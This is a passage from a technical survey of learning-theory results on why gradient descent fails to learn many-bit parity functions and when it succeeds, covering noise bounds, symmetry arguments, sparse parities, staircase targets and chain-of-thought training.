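The first three limits multiply to 2^(0.3n), and dividing by σ increases this by a factor of at most 2^(0.05n). Multiplying by 2^(−n/2) leaves at most 2^(−0.15n), apart from a factor for the number of weights. For large n, this is below the 2^(−n/10) in the theorem. At n = 1,000, the noise can have a standard deviation as small as 10⁻¹⁵, and there can be as many as 10³⁰ steps.

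This noise is quite different from wrong labels. Abbe and Sandon observe that if we added equally small noise to the labels, rounding would remove it and Gaussian elimination would still find the parity.

### Which conditions the theorem needs

Abbe and Sandon argue informally that none of the conditions can be dropped. Without a limit on size, the network could contain a separate section for every possible target. With unlimited steps, random movement might reach a good setting by chance. The step size and the gradient entries need limits because a huge step, or a weight with an enormous effect, could make up for the tiny signal. Noise prevents the amplification described above, in which parts of the network start balanced at a maximum. Without low cross-predictability, the class might be easy to learn.

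The bound also depends on the batch size. With one example per step, CP_m equals 1 and the bound becomes 1/2 + JF/σ, which is useless unless the noise is at least twice the total junk flow. The general bound is weak even for fairly large batches. If JF/σ is 10, it guarantees an accuracy below 51% only for batches of about 10¹² examples or more, so the theorem gives little information about batches used in practice. SGD can learn parities with one example per step and specially designed starting weights.

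SGD also fails if each step can change only a few weights. Suppose each weight is stored in a number of bits proportional to log n, and the number of weights changed per step grows more slowly than n/log n. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD then can't learn parities within 2^(n/24) steps, even if it trains on one example at a time. Each step can store too few bits to save the whole input string, which elimination needs. If each step can change a number of weights proportional to n, their specially designed network can learn parities.

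Noisy full-gradient training of polynomial size and length can learn parities on k bits when k is fixed, using a network whose first layer contains every candidate parity. It fails when k grows with n, because cross-predictability then falls faster than any inverse power of n. The same division holds for statistical queries. High cross-predictability doesn't guarantee success, however. A class might contain a constant function often enough to keep cross-predictability high, while most draws from it are completely random functions that no algorithm can learn.

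Their 2018 paper suggests why ordinary image tasks may be easier. A random network's output is likely to be slightly correlated with whether the top-left pixel is sky blue. The pixel's color is correlated with whether the picture was taken outdoors, which is correlated with the objects in it, so training starts with a slight correlation it can improve. Abbe and Sandon believe this is true of images and sounds, but they don't measure the cross-predictability of real data.

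### No bad local minima, but a very flat saddle

The variance bound does not show whether bad local minima also contribute, as Gülçehre and Bengio had supposed. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in tree tensor networks, a simplified type of network that can compute parities. Each node of the tree takes one or more vectors and returns another, and its output is linear in each input separately, as xy is linear in x and in y. To compute a parity, the network represents bit 0 as the vector (1, 0) and bit 1 as (0, 1). A node with two inputs then has eight adjustable numbers, and with one setting of them it adds its two input bits mod 2. A balanced tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of n bits.

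Furman and colleagues call a setting of the weights minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. They proved that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum with zero loss. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps the weights minimum-norm if they start that way. From a setting that isn't minimum-norm and has loss above zero, some continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss increasing along the way. These results hold for every target that the tree can represent exactly, including parity, so under these conditions bad local minima can't explain why some targets are harder than others.

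Training can still slow down near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. In these networks, every saddle point has a node that doesn't use all the dimensions available on one of its connections. For the parity of all n bits, Furman and colleagues examine the setting in which every adjustable number is ½. The network then outputs (½, ½) for every input, so it predicts no better than a coin toss, although they describe it as halfway to learning the parity. Its loss of 1/8 is halfway between the loss of an all-zero network and zero.

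They prove that this point is a saddle of order at least n/2. Within a small distance δ of it, the loss can fall by at most

C · δ^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C. At an ordinary saddle the loss falls in proportion to δ². Ignoring constants, which may depend on n, a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.01 at an ordinary saddle but by at most 10⁻³³ here if n = 64.

The exponent comes from the structure of the tree. The tree matches the parity better than chance only if all n/2 bottom nodes respond to their inputs and the top node favours one answer over the other. Near the saddle, the change in each of these n/2 + 1 nodes contributes a small factor, and the improvement depends on the product of these factors.

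Furman and colleagues suggest that saddles like this may be why hard targets are hard to learn, but they haven't proved it. Their parity result concerns one point, and they don't show that training has to pass near it. The absence of bad local minima also depends on assumptions, including squared error and a tree structure, and they give examples where bad minima appear when the assumptions are relaxed. Some ordinary neural networks are known to have bad minima.

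The parity in their example is also fixed in advance, so the class contains only one target. Its cross-predictability is therefore 1, and so neither the variance bound nor the noise theorem gives any reason to expect training to fail on that class.

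## One fixed target and random starting weights

Kearns's theorem and Abbe and Sandon's noise bound don't cover a single known target, such as the full parity (the parity of all n bits), which Furman and colleagues analysed. A statistical query learner can output such a target without making a query.

In ordinary training, the task is fixed and the starting weights are chosen at random, independently of the task. A proof that such training fails on one particular parity has to use this randomness, because someone who knew the parity could choose starting weights that already compute it.

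### Relabelling the inputs

One way to use it is through symmetry. Assume that every input connects to every unit of the first layer, and that the first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution. Abbe and Sandon outline an argument that goes as follows for the parity on a subset S of k bits:

1. Take any training run on this parity, and shuffle the positions of the input bits. The labels are now the parity on some other subset S′ of k bits.
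2. Shuffle the starting weights of the first layer in the same way. Each unit then multiplies every bit by the same weight as before, so the outputs, losses and gradients match those of the original run.
3. The two runs stay matched at every later step. Independent Gaussian noise doesn't interfere, because shuffling it leaves its distribution unchanged.
4. The shuffled starting weights were exactly as likely as the original ones. Training therefore has the same chance of reaching any given accuracy on S′ as on S.

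Shuffling the input bits can turn S into any other subset of the same size, so the expected accuracy on one k-bit parity equals the average over all of them. When there are many k-bit parities, two random ones are almost always uncorrelated, so the noise theorem limits this average for every choice of starting weights. The same limit therefore applies to the expected accuracy on each parity.

Mathematicians call the set of relabelled versions of a function its orbit. The argument works for other functions with large orbits, and *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) uses it to bound the learning of a single function from number theory. For parities on 100 bits, the orbits have these sizes:

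| Bits in the parity (k) | Parities in the orbit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 10 | about 17 trillion |
| 50 | about 10²⁹ |
| 90 | about 17 trillion |
| 97 | 161,700 |
| 99 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 |

Shuffling the input bits leaves the full parity unchanged, so its orbit has one member and the argument gives no bound. Parities that omit only a few bits have orbits too small for a strong bound. But Shoshani and Shamir point out that, in practice, the full parity is no easier for gradient methods to learn than parities of fewer bits.

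### Sign flips and rotations

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, extended the argument to other transformations of the inputs. A training method is equivariant under a transformation g if it makes no difference, statistically, whether one trains on the original inputs or trains on transformed inputs and also applies g to every new input. For fully connected networks, the distribution of the first-layer weights determines which transformations qualify:

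- Independent draws from any one distribution allow permutations of the inputs.
- If that distribution is also symmetric around zero, one may flip the signs of inputs as well.
- Gaussian draws with mean zero allow all rotations.

Their bound uses a quantity C, which measures how well a single guess h can match all the transformed versions of the target f at once:

C = max over h of E_g[(E_x[f(g(x))·h(x)])²]

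Here h ranges over functions with a mean square of 1, and g is a random transformation from the group. After T steps of noisy gradient descent, the probability that the squared error is at least ε below that of a network that always outputs zero is at most

ηR√(TC)/(2τ) + C/ε

where η is the step size, R the limit on the length of the output's gradient, and τ the standard deviation of the noise. For a parity on k of n bits, C is one divided by the size of the orbit. With n = 100, k = 50, a million steps and ηR/τ equal to a million, the probability of improving the error by 0.01 is below two in a million.

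The larger groups don't help with the full parity. Flipping the signs of input coordinates turns it into itself or its negative, and any guess has the same squared correlation with both. The theorem also requires the transformations to preserve the distribution of inputs, which rotations generally don't do because they turn a string of plus and minus ones into something that isn't such a string.

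Abbe and Boix-Adserà also worked out exactly which functions of bits a fully connected network can learn from some independent, symmetric start. They count a function as learned if, with 90% probability, the network beats the constant zero by an inverse power of n, which is a much lower standard than 51% accuracy. The network can meet this standard if and only if the target has a noticeable correlation with some parity on at most a constant number of bits, or on all but a constant number. The full parity is therefore learnable in this sense. Two layers are enough, and adding more doesn't make any other functions learnable.

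### A hard target for single-example training

These bounds require noisy gradients averaged over large batches. For SGD on single examples, Abbe and Boix-Adserà instead assume that learning parity with noise is hard. Their target is the sum mod 8 of n inputs, each plus or minus one.

If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, a network that learns this sum must do equally well when someone negates the inputs in a secret subset S. Let m be the number of −1s among those inputs. Negating them changes the sum by 4m − 2|S|, where |S| is the size of S. Modulo 8, 4m is 0 if m is even and 4 if m is odd, so the new label reveals the parity on S to anyone who knows x and |S|. An attacker with noisy examples of a hidden parity could therefore convert them into noisy examples of this sum, train the network on them, and recover the parity from its predictions.

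So if no efficient algorithm can learn noisy parities on half of the bits, SGD can't reach an average squared error of 0.0001 on the sum in polynomial time. The result covers fully connected networks of any depth, trained on mini-batches or single examples. But it requires random label noise. With clean labels, Gaussian elimination would recover S and the proof would fail.

### Measuring alignment before training

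To calculate an orbit one has to know the target, whereas a practitioner usually has only labelled data. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, proposed a measure that one can estimate from data and an untrained network. The initial alignment of a target f with a network is

INAL = max over units v of E_w[(E_x[f(x)·N_v(x)])²]

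where N_v(x) is the output of unit v, and E_w averages over the random starting weights. It is the average squared correlation between the target and whichever unit has the largest such average.

Their theorem concerns functions f of n uniformly random bits with values ±1. Suppose that the initial alignment of f with a single unit, whose weights are Gaussian with variance 1/n, shrinks faster than every inverse power of n. If we then add irrelevant inputs to bring the total to n^(1+ε), for any fixed ε above zero, noisy gradient descent can't learn f on the longer inputs, even weakly, with a fully connected network of polynomial size and a polynomial number of steps. This holds for any independent, identically distributed starting weights. The unit used to measure alignment must have an activation that they call expressive. ReLU is expressive, but polynomials aren't, because a polynomial of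 degree k has zero alignment with a parity on k + 1 bits even though gradient descent can learn that parity when k is fixed.

The proof writes f as a sum of parities. The alignment of f is the sum of the alignments of those parities, each weighted by its squared coefficient. An expressive unit has an alignment of at least order n^(−(k+1)) with a k-bit parity, so a function with negligible alignment must consist almost entirely of parities on many bits. The irrelevant inputs then give the function a large orbit. For example, the full parity on 30 bits is the only function in its orbit, but with 30 irrelevant inputs added it becomes one of about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ parities on 30 of 60 bits.

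So the theorem still depends on orbits, and it applies only to the padded function. The padding can matter, since Abbe and colleagues mention a network with cosine units and weights of plus or minus one that can learn the full parity on n bits but fails when n irrelevant inputs are added. They conjecture that small alignment also makes the full parity hard for certain symmetric networks.

In an experiment on 100-bit inputs, the majority vote had about 20 times the initial alignment of a three-bit parity or a nine-bit "staircase" function. A two-layer ReLU network trained for 100 passes generalised poorly on the parity and the staircase. Abbe and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on three pairs of image classes, such as cats and dogs, and found that a large difference in alignment went with a large difference in accuracy. Three pairs are little evidence. The three-bit parity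 also isn't hard in the theorem's sense, because its alignment shrinks only polynomially.

### Every fixed parity, with Gaussian weights

Shoshani and Shamir proved a bound for each individual parity, including the parity of all the input bits, without using orbits. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. The loss is minus the average of the output times the label, so it is 0 for a network that outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity. The starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and each full-gradient step of size η adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

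Let the parity involve k bits, with k larger than a constant times the logarithm of the relevant quantities, such as the number of units and the number of steps T. After T steps the loss is within e^(−k/18) of zero with probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−k/18)

The proof bounds the correlation between a parity and the on/off state of a hidden unit, which is 1 if the unit's weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. This correlation controls the gradient. For Gaussian weights and no added constant, Shoshani and Shamir show that the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4).

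The squared correlation can be written as an average over two independent inputs x and y. Averaging over the weights then gives the probability that a random direction has both x and y on its positive side. This probability depends only on the angle between x and y, so it can be written as a series in powers of x·y. Powers lower than k can't involve all k bits of the parity, so these terms average to zero when multiplied by the two labels, leaving only exponentially small terms.

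For the full parity on 200 bits, the typical correlation is below 4 × 10⁻¹¹, but it would be 0.028 if all the weights had the same size. Because such exceptional weights exist, Shoshani and Shamir also have to prove that training is unlikely to find them. They compare the training run with an altered one that treats every tiny gradient as exactly zero. The noise makes the two runs nearly indistinguishable. The altered run is a random walk until it reaches a region with large gradients, which almost never happens in a run of reasonable length.

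The constants are loose. With 2,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, σ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the theorem applies only to parities on more than about 1,160 bits, while experiments already fail at around 30. The noise added at each step is also unrealistic, because it is as large as the starting weights. The proof depends on the linear loss, which keeps the weights equally likely to point in any direction. For the usual squared error, Shoshani and Shamir could handle only a single ReLU unit. Some setting of that unit lowers the error from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²) when k is even and at least 4, but noisy gradient descent reduces the error by only an exponentially small amount in any reasonable number of steps.

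### Weights of plus or minus one

Gaussian draws rarely produce weights of equal size, but a programmer can choose such weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) set each starting first-layer weight to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network can then learn the full parity with perfect accuracy.

The reason is visible in a single unit. If the signs of its weights and inputs differ in j positions, its weighted sum is n − 2j, and the parity of the inputs is (−1)ʲ times the product of the weights. For n = 4, the sums 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 correspond to alternating parities. The sum therefore determines the full parity, even though the weights were chosen at random, without using the target. After the ReLU, a weak correlation with the label remains. At n = 50, the average of output times label is about 0.057 in absolute value.

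If the output weights start at zero, a single full-gradient step on the linear loss gives each unit an output weight proportional to its correlation with the parity. The units' combined output then favours the right answer on every input. About n⁴ ReLU units are enough, ignoring constants, or n² if their output is capped at 5. SGD with any batch size also succeeds in polynomially many steps. Training also works for parities that omit a fixed number of bits, but needs more units. The full-parity result still holds if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of order 1/n is added to the weights.

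With Gaussian starting weights, the same kind of network fails on every parity of at least n/2 bits. Abbe and colleagues prove that when it is trained by noisy full-gradient descent on the linear loss, its accuracy stays exponentially close to 50% unless the number of steps or some other quantity is exponential in n. The gradient noise can be much smaller than the starting weights, which removes one objection to Shoshani and Shamir's setting. They also prove failure on the full parity when the starting weights are plus or minus one with Gaussian noise added, provided the noise level is above some constant. They leave open what happens for noise levels between that constant and 1/n.

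Their proof uses the average squared distance between the gradient on the target and the gradient on coin-flip labels, which they call gradient alignment. If this distance stays below δ throughout the random walk that training would follow on coin-flip labels, the accuracy is at most 1/2 + T√δ/(2τ). The result resembles Abbe and Sandon's earlier noise theorem, but it applies only to the given target and distribution of starting weights.

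Abbe and colleagues tested the full parity on 50 bits using a network with three hidden layers, SGD with batches of 64, and the hinge loss. They ran each experiment with seven random seeds. Accuracy fell as they added more Gaussian noise to the plus-or-minus-one starting weights. The network still learned something with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, but not on longer inputs.

Other discrete starting weights failed too. In one test, between a fifth and a half of the weights were zero. A unit with even one zero weight doesn't depend on that input, so its correlation with the full parity is exactly zero. In another test, the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Flipping either one input or two can then change the sum by 4, which mixes odd and even counts. The experiments used a different loss from the proofs, a deeper network and ordinary mini-batches, which suggests that the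 difference between the two kinds of starting weights isn't limited to the conditions of the proofs.

### What a random start rules out

Neither coin tosses nor Gaussian draws depend on the target, yet training learns the full parity from coin-toss starting weights and not from Gaussian ones. Randomness by itself therefore doesn't make training fail. If the starting weights are independent and identically distributed, training performs equally well on a target and on any version of it with the input bits relabelled. A typical parity on half the bits has far too many such versions for noisy training on large batches to succeed. For a function with few or no other versions, the distribution of the weights matters, and the architecture may too.

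There is some evidence that networks with common architectures and starting weights also fail to learn a fixed global parity. In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks to generate bit strings from fixed distributions. In one test, each string recorded which checks in an error-correcting code had failed. Every error flipped two checks, so the number of failures was always even. When more than about 11% of the bits in the code were wrong, a convolutional network trained on 7-by-7 grids of checks failed to learn this rule. Kumar and colleagues explain the failure by assuming that training responds only to small groups of bits. They justify this assumption partly from experience and prove it only in certain cases.

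Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data seldom has the exact symmetries that orbit arguments require. The theorems for the full parity also don't cover SGD that starts from Gaussian weights and trains on single, correctly labelled examples. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities remain hard in that setting for an extremely broad class of architectures. Some restriction is necessary, because SGD can carry out Gaussian elimination when the starting weights are specially designed.

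## Parities that gradient descent does learn

Ordinary networks with ordinary random starting weights can learn some parities. The negative results so far concern parities on many bits, with uniformly random inputs and labels that give only the final answer. The difficulty depends on all three conditions, so training can succeed if the parity is sparse, the inputs are biased, or the labels also reward partial success.

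### Sparse parities and the long plateau

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of k bits out of 10, 20 or 30, where k was 2, 3 or 4. Six of their fifteen main configurations had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units. Eight had a single unit with an unusual activation, such as a zigzag or a sine wave. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs. They also tried transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each training step used a fresh batch of 1 to 1,024 examples.

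Nearly every combination of network, batch size, loss and starting distribution could learn these parities by a lenient criterion. A combination succeeded if, with the best of four learning rates, at least five of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. Transformers, and networks barely wide enough to represent the parity, needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, but the exponent was larger for longer strings.

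In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Barak and colleagues found several signs that SGD was not simply searching at random until it happened on the answer. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so some runs should finish very early, but in a million runs, none finished much sooner than the median. Repeating a run from the same starting weights with different examples gave almost the same curve, whereas changing the starting weights could change the training time a lot. Making the network wider also stopped helping after a point, although it would let a random search try more guesses at once.

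### How the first gradient marks the relevant bits

Barak and colleagues found a better explanation in the very first gradient. Take a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, and let the loss be minus the output times the label. The gradient entry for weight i is then

−E[y·xᵢ·on(x)]

where y is the label and on(x) is 1 if the sum of the inputs is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. If bit i belongs to the secret subset, multiplying the parity by xᵢ removes that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If it doesn't, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The on/off function is essentially a majority vote, which usually correlates more strongly with smaller parities. The gradient is therefore larger at the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, because the correlations of a function with the parities are also known as its Fourier coefficients.

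A parity of bits 1 and 2 out of five illustrates the effect. The majority vote of five signs has correlation 3/8 with each single bit and −1/8 with each parity of three bits. Since the on/off function is half the majority vote plus a constant, the gradient entries are −3/16 for the two relevant weights and +1/16 for the other three, so one step of gradient descent raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest.

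The gap shrinks as n and k grow. For a parity of four bits out of 51, the relevant entries are about 0.0011 in size and the others about 0.00007. Identifying all four bits from a single gradient would take roughly 20 million examples, while Gaussian elimination needs about 60. In general the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes around n^(k−1) examples.

Barak and colleagues used this to prove that SGD learns sparse parities with a two-layer ReLU network whose width doesn't depend on n. The proof requires starting weights of ±1 and batches of about nᵏ examples, but Gaussian weights and batches of one also worked in their experiments. They couldn't prove that the necessary gap is large enough for other starting weights, though their measurements suggest it is.

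To explain the plateau, they analysed a PolyNet that splits the input into k equal blocks, with one relevant bit in each. Its output is the product of k weighted sums, one per block. The population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If they all start at 1, they stay equal, and their common value w follows

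dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 4 the solution is w = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = ½. If each block has 100 bits, the relevant weight has to reach about 5 before it outweighs the other 99 bits often enough for 51% accuracy, and this takes 96% of the time until t = ½. Barak and colleagues prove that for k of at least 3 this fraction of the time approaches 100% as the blocks get longer. The relevant weights grow throughout the plateau, but the accuracy barely changes until near the end.

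In ordinary networks, they looked for the same hidden progress by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew during the plateau and distinguished training on a parity from training on random labels.

### Fewer examples and shorter plateaus

The 2022 theorem requires around n^(k+1) examples in total. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. For four bits out of 100, ignoring constants as well, the number of examples drops from ten billion to a million. Each example supplies a gradient with about n entries per unit, so the total number of queries is around nᵏ, which matches the SQ lower bound.

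They used sign SGD, which ignores the size of each gradient entry and moves the weight a fixed distance up or down. Entries below a threshold count as zero, which keeps sampling noise from moving the irrelevant weights. The units raise their weighted sum to the power k, so the architecture already contains the size of the parity. For k = 2, four such units can compute the parity of the first two bits, because

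2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

In general about 2ᵏ units suffice, one for each pattern of signs on the relevant bits.

Other methods need fewer examples but more computation. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Suzuki and colleagues for a method that needs only about n examples for any fixed k, but exponentially many units and training steps. This trade-off is unnecessary for k = 2. Glasgow showed in the same year that SGD on a narrow two-layer ReLU network learns the parity from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors.

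The SQ limit requires about as many queries as there are sparse parities on k bits, up to a factor that depends only on k. So even at its best, this kind of training takes about as much work as testing every candidate parity.

More recent work has tried to shorten the plateau when training reuses a fixed set of examples. In that setting a network often memorises its training set and generalises only much later, which researchers call grokking. Barak and colleagues had observed this with sparse parities on small samples. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute the delay to gradients that are much stronger in some directions than in others. Their method rescales each layer's gradient so that training moves equally fast in every direction. On parities of two bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50, it generalised much sooner than the methods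 they compared it with. Their theory explains the delay for a linear classifier with one strong and one weak feature. If the weak feature has variance ε, ordinary gradient descent can take about 1/ε steps to learn it. They don't prove a corresponding result for parities.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) tests seven additions to training. Most of the improvement on sparse parity came from homeostasis, which regulates how active the units are, and structural plasticity, which changes the network's connections during training. The fifteen best configurations all used both, and the fastest reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 17 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Most hidden units in the successful networks ended up inactive, so a small group did the computation.

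These methods can save a lot of training time on a given problem, but neither result shows that the work grows more slowly with n and k than the SQ bound allows.

### Inputs that reveal the subset

A parity on many bits can also be easy if the inputs aren't uniform. Suppose every bit is independently +1 with probability ¾, so its average is ½, and the label is x₁x₂x₃. Multiplying the label by x₁ leaves x₂x₃, whose average is ½ × ½ = ¼. Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit such as x₄ gives the product of four different bits, whose average is 1/16. The average product with the label is therefore four times as large for a relevant bit as for an irrelevant one, and a few hundred examples are enough to see the difference clearly. With uniform inputs, both averages would be zero.

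Larger parities need a stronger bias. If each bit has average μ, the two averages are μ^(k−1) and μ^(k+1). For k = 20 and μ = ½, both are at most about two in a million. But if each bit is +1 with probability 95%, so μ = 0.9, they are about 0.135 and 0.109, and tens of thousands of examples are enough to distinguish them.

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proved that a standard network can learn parities from a different kind of non-uniform input. Half of the examples are uniform. In the other half, the irrelevant bits are still random, but all k relevant bits have the same value, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Because k is odd, the product of the relevant bits equals their common value, so each relevant bit matches the label in this half. Over all the data, each relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label, while every irrelevant bit has a correlation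 of zero.

With 400 examples, the sampling error in such a correlation is about 0.05, so the relevant bits are easy to spot. A statistical query learner would need only n queries, with a tolerance just below ¼. This doesn't contradict Kearns's theorem, whose proof requires the parities to be uncorrelated under the input distribution.

The network still has to learn the parity. A single relevant bit predicts the label perfectly on the non-uniform half of the data but only half the time on the uniform half, for an overall accuracy of 75%. To do better, the network must use what it learns from the non-uniform examples to classify the uniform ones.

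Training does this in two stages. In the first gradient step, some hidden units develop nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and near-zero weights on the others, so the output of each depends mainly on the sum of the relevant bits. As with the zigzag of ReLUs, a suitable combination of such units computes the parity. The remaining steps find that combination, mostly by adjusting the output weights.

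Daniely and Malach also proved that a linear classifier on a fixed list of features cannot do as well on all these targets unless the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential in k. The network succeeds because its first step creates new features from the data.

Their guarantee for the network holds only for very long inputs. One term in its error bound requires the number of units to be well above k¹⁶, and another requires √n to be well above k times that number. Ignoring constants, n must therefore exceed k³⁴, which is about 10¹⁶ for three bits. The proof also uses gradients averaged over the whole distribution. It shows that the mechanism works in principle, and a network might well succeed with far shorter inputs.

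Someone generating data can bias every bit towards +1 without knowing the secret subset, but must know the subset to make exactly the relevant bits agree with one another. Real data might contain such agreement anyway, for instance if the relevant inputs have a common cause.

### Staircases

Training can also find a many-bit parity with uniform inputs, provided that the target contains simpler terms that lead up to it. Compare these two targets on n uniform bits, where the learner doesn't know which positions play the roles of 1, 2 and 3:

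x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

With the bare product, a learner gets no credit for finding one or two of the three bits. The second target correlates with x₁ alone. Once the learner has found that bit, it can multiply the target by x₁ to get

1 + x₂ + x₂x₃

and now x₂ is visible on its own. Multiplying by x₂ in turn exposes x₃. With n = 50, a learner that tests correlations one at a time has to check at most 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 candidates. For the bare product it may have to check all 19,600. There are six times as many possible targets of the second kind, because the order of the bits matters, and yet they are much easier to learn.

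Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The staircase property*, using ten bits out of 30. They trained the same five-layer residual network, which has connections that skip over layers, on each target with identical settings. It learned the ten-step staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the product of the ten bits alone. During training on the staircase, the network's output became correlated first with x₁, then with x₁x₂, and so on up to the product of all ten bits, the same parity it had failed to learn when that was the only target.

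A function has the staircase property if, for every parity of two or more bits that appears in it, a parity of all but one of those bits also appears. The coefficients must also be neither too small nor too large. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn every such function in time polynomial in n, the number of terms and the range of the coefficients. The network has no specially arranged parts, but its units square their weighted sums, and the algorithm trains them one at a time, layer by layer. The proof therefore doesn't cover the residual network in the experiment.

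Gradient descent may need a target's low-degree terms even when a statistical query learner doesn't. Suppose the target includes the product of all n bits and the terms just below it, each with one bit fewer than the last, but none of the lower ones. A statistical query learner can work down from the full parity by checking which bit is missing from the next term, which takes at most n queries per step. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent on ordinary networks can't learn such a function when many terms are missing and many remain.

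A parity of biased bits contains a staircase of its own. Write each bit as its average μ plus a fluctuation uᵢ. The three-bit parity then becomes

(μ + u₁)(μ + u₂)(μ + u₃) = μ³ + μ²(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + μ(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃

The single-bit terms let gradient descent find the relevant bits one at a time. With uniform inputs, μ is zero and only the last term remains.

### Leap complexity

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows which targets a two-layer network can learn when the number of SGD steps is only proportional to n. The condition is that the target's parities can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that hasn't appeared before. The target doesn't need to contain a parity of every size. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets the condition although it has no two-bit parity. The condition is necessary and, apart from some exceptional choices of coefficients, sufficient.

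Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to targets whose parities may add several new bits at once. For any ordering of the target's parities, consider the largest number of new bits that a single parity adds. The target's leap is the smallest value of this number over all orderings. They conjectured that the number of SGD steps needed grows as n^(leap−1) or n, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors.

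| Target | Leap | Conjectured growth in steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | n |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ |

The last two rows differ only in the term x₁x₂x₃. At n = 100, adding it to the six-bit parity reduces the conjectured growth factor from ten billion to ten thousand.

The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose starting weights have no preferred direction, trained with a fresh example at each step on targets that depend on a fixed number of bits. If training can reuse examples, the authors expect the number needed to grow only as the larger of n and n^(leap/2). They proved a version of the main conjecture for some targets with Gaussian inputs, using a two-layer network and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time. For inputs made of bits, it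 remains unproven but is supported by experiments and by matching lower bounds for a restricted kind of query.

In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100-bit inputs. The target was the sum of four parities, on the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The loss fell in stages separated by plateaus, as the network learned one parity after another. During each plateau, the weights stayed near a saddle point until the network had found enough of the next group of bits.

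SGD therefore follows a curriculum, a sequence from easier to harder material, whenever the target contains one. Whoever chooses the training examples can also supply a curriculum. Kou and colleagues mention a 2023 result by Abbe and others for data that mix sparse inputs, where one of the two values is rare, with dense ones. Noisy gradient descent that follows a curriculum on this mixture learns a sparse parity from about n examples. In effect, the network can identify the relevant bits from the sparse inputs and then use them on the dense ones.

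A teacher can also make a parity easier to learn by revealing part of the answer. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a sequence of tasks in which nearly every target is a parity of three bits. Showing the learner an earlier part of the solution gives it one of those bits, so it only has to learn a parity of two. Under the leap conjecture, this lowers the number of steps from order n² to order n.

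### Labels for the intermediate steps

Gradient descent can succeed with intermediate labels where it fails without them, as it did on Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' pictures of lines. For parities, the obvious intermediate labels are the running parities of the bits in the secret subset. If the subset is {1, 3, 4} and the input is 1001, the relevant bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the running parities are 1, 1 and 0. Adding two successive running parities mod 2 gives the bit that was added between them. A learner that sees the running parities can therefore find the subset one position at a time, by checking which input bit always equals that sum.

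Language models can write out these intermediate results as a chain of thought, a sequence of steps that ends in the answer. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied how much these steps help in training. They extended a 2023 result by Wies and colleagues that recurrent networks learn parities efficiently when trained with intermediate labels.

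Their chain combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. A parity on 32 of 64 bits takes 31 steps, each combining one pair. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose the 32 bits, but each step has at most 4,371 candidate pairs.

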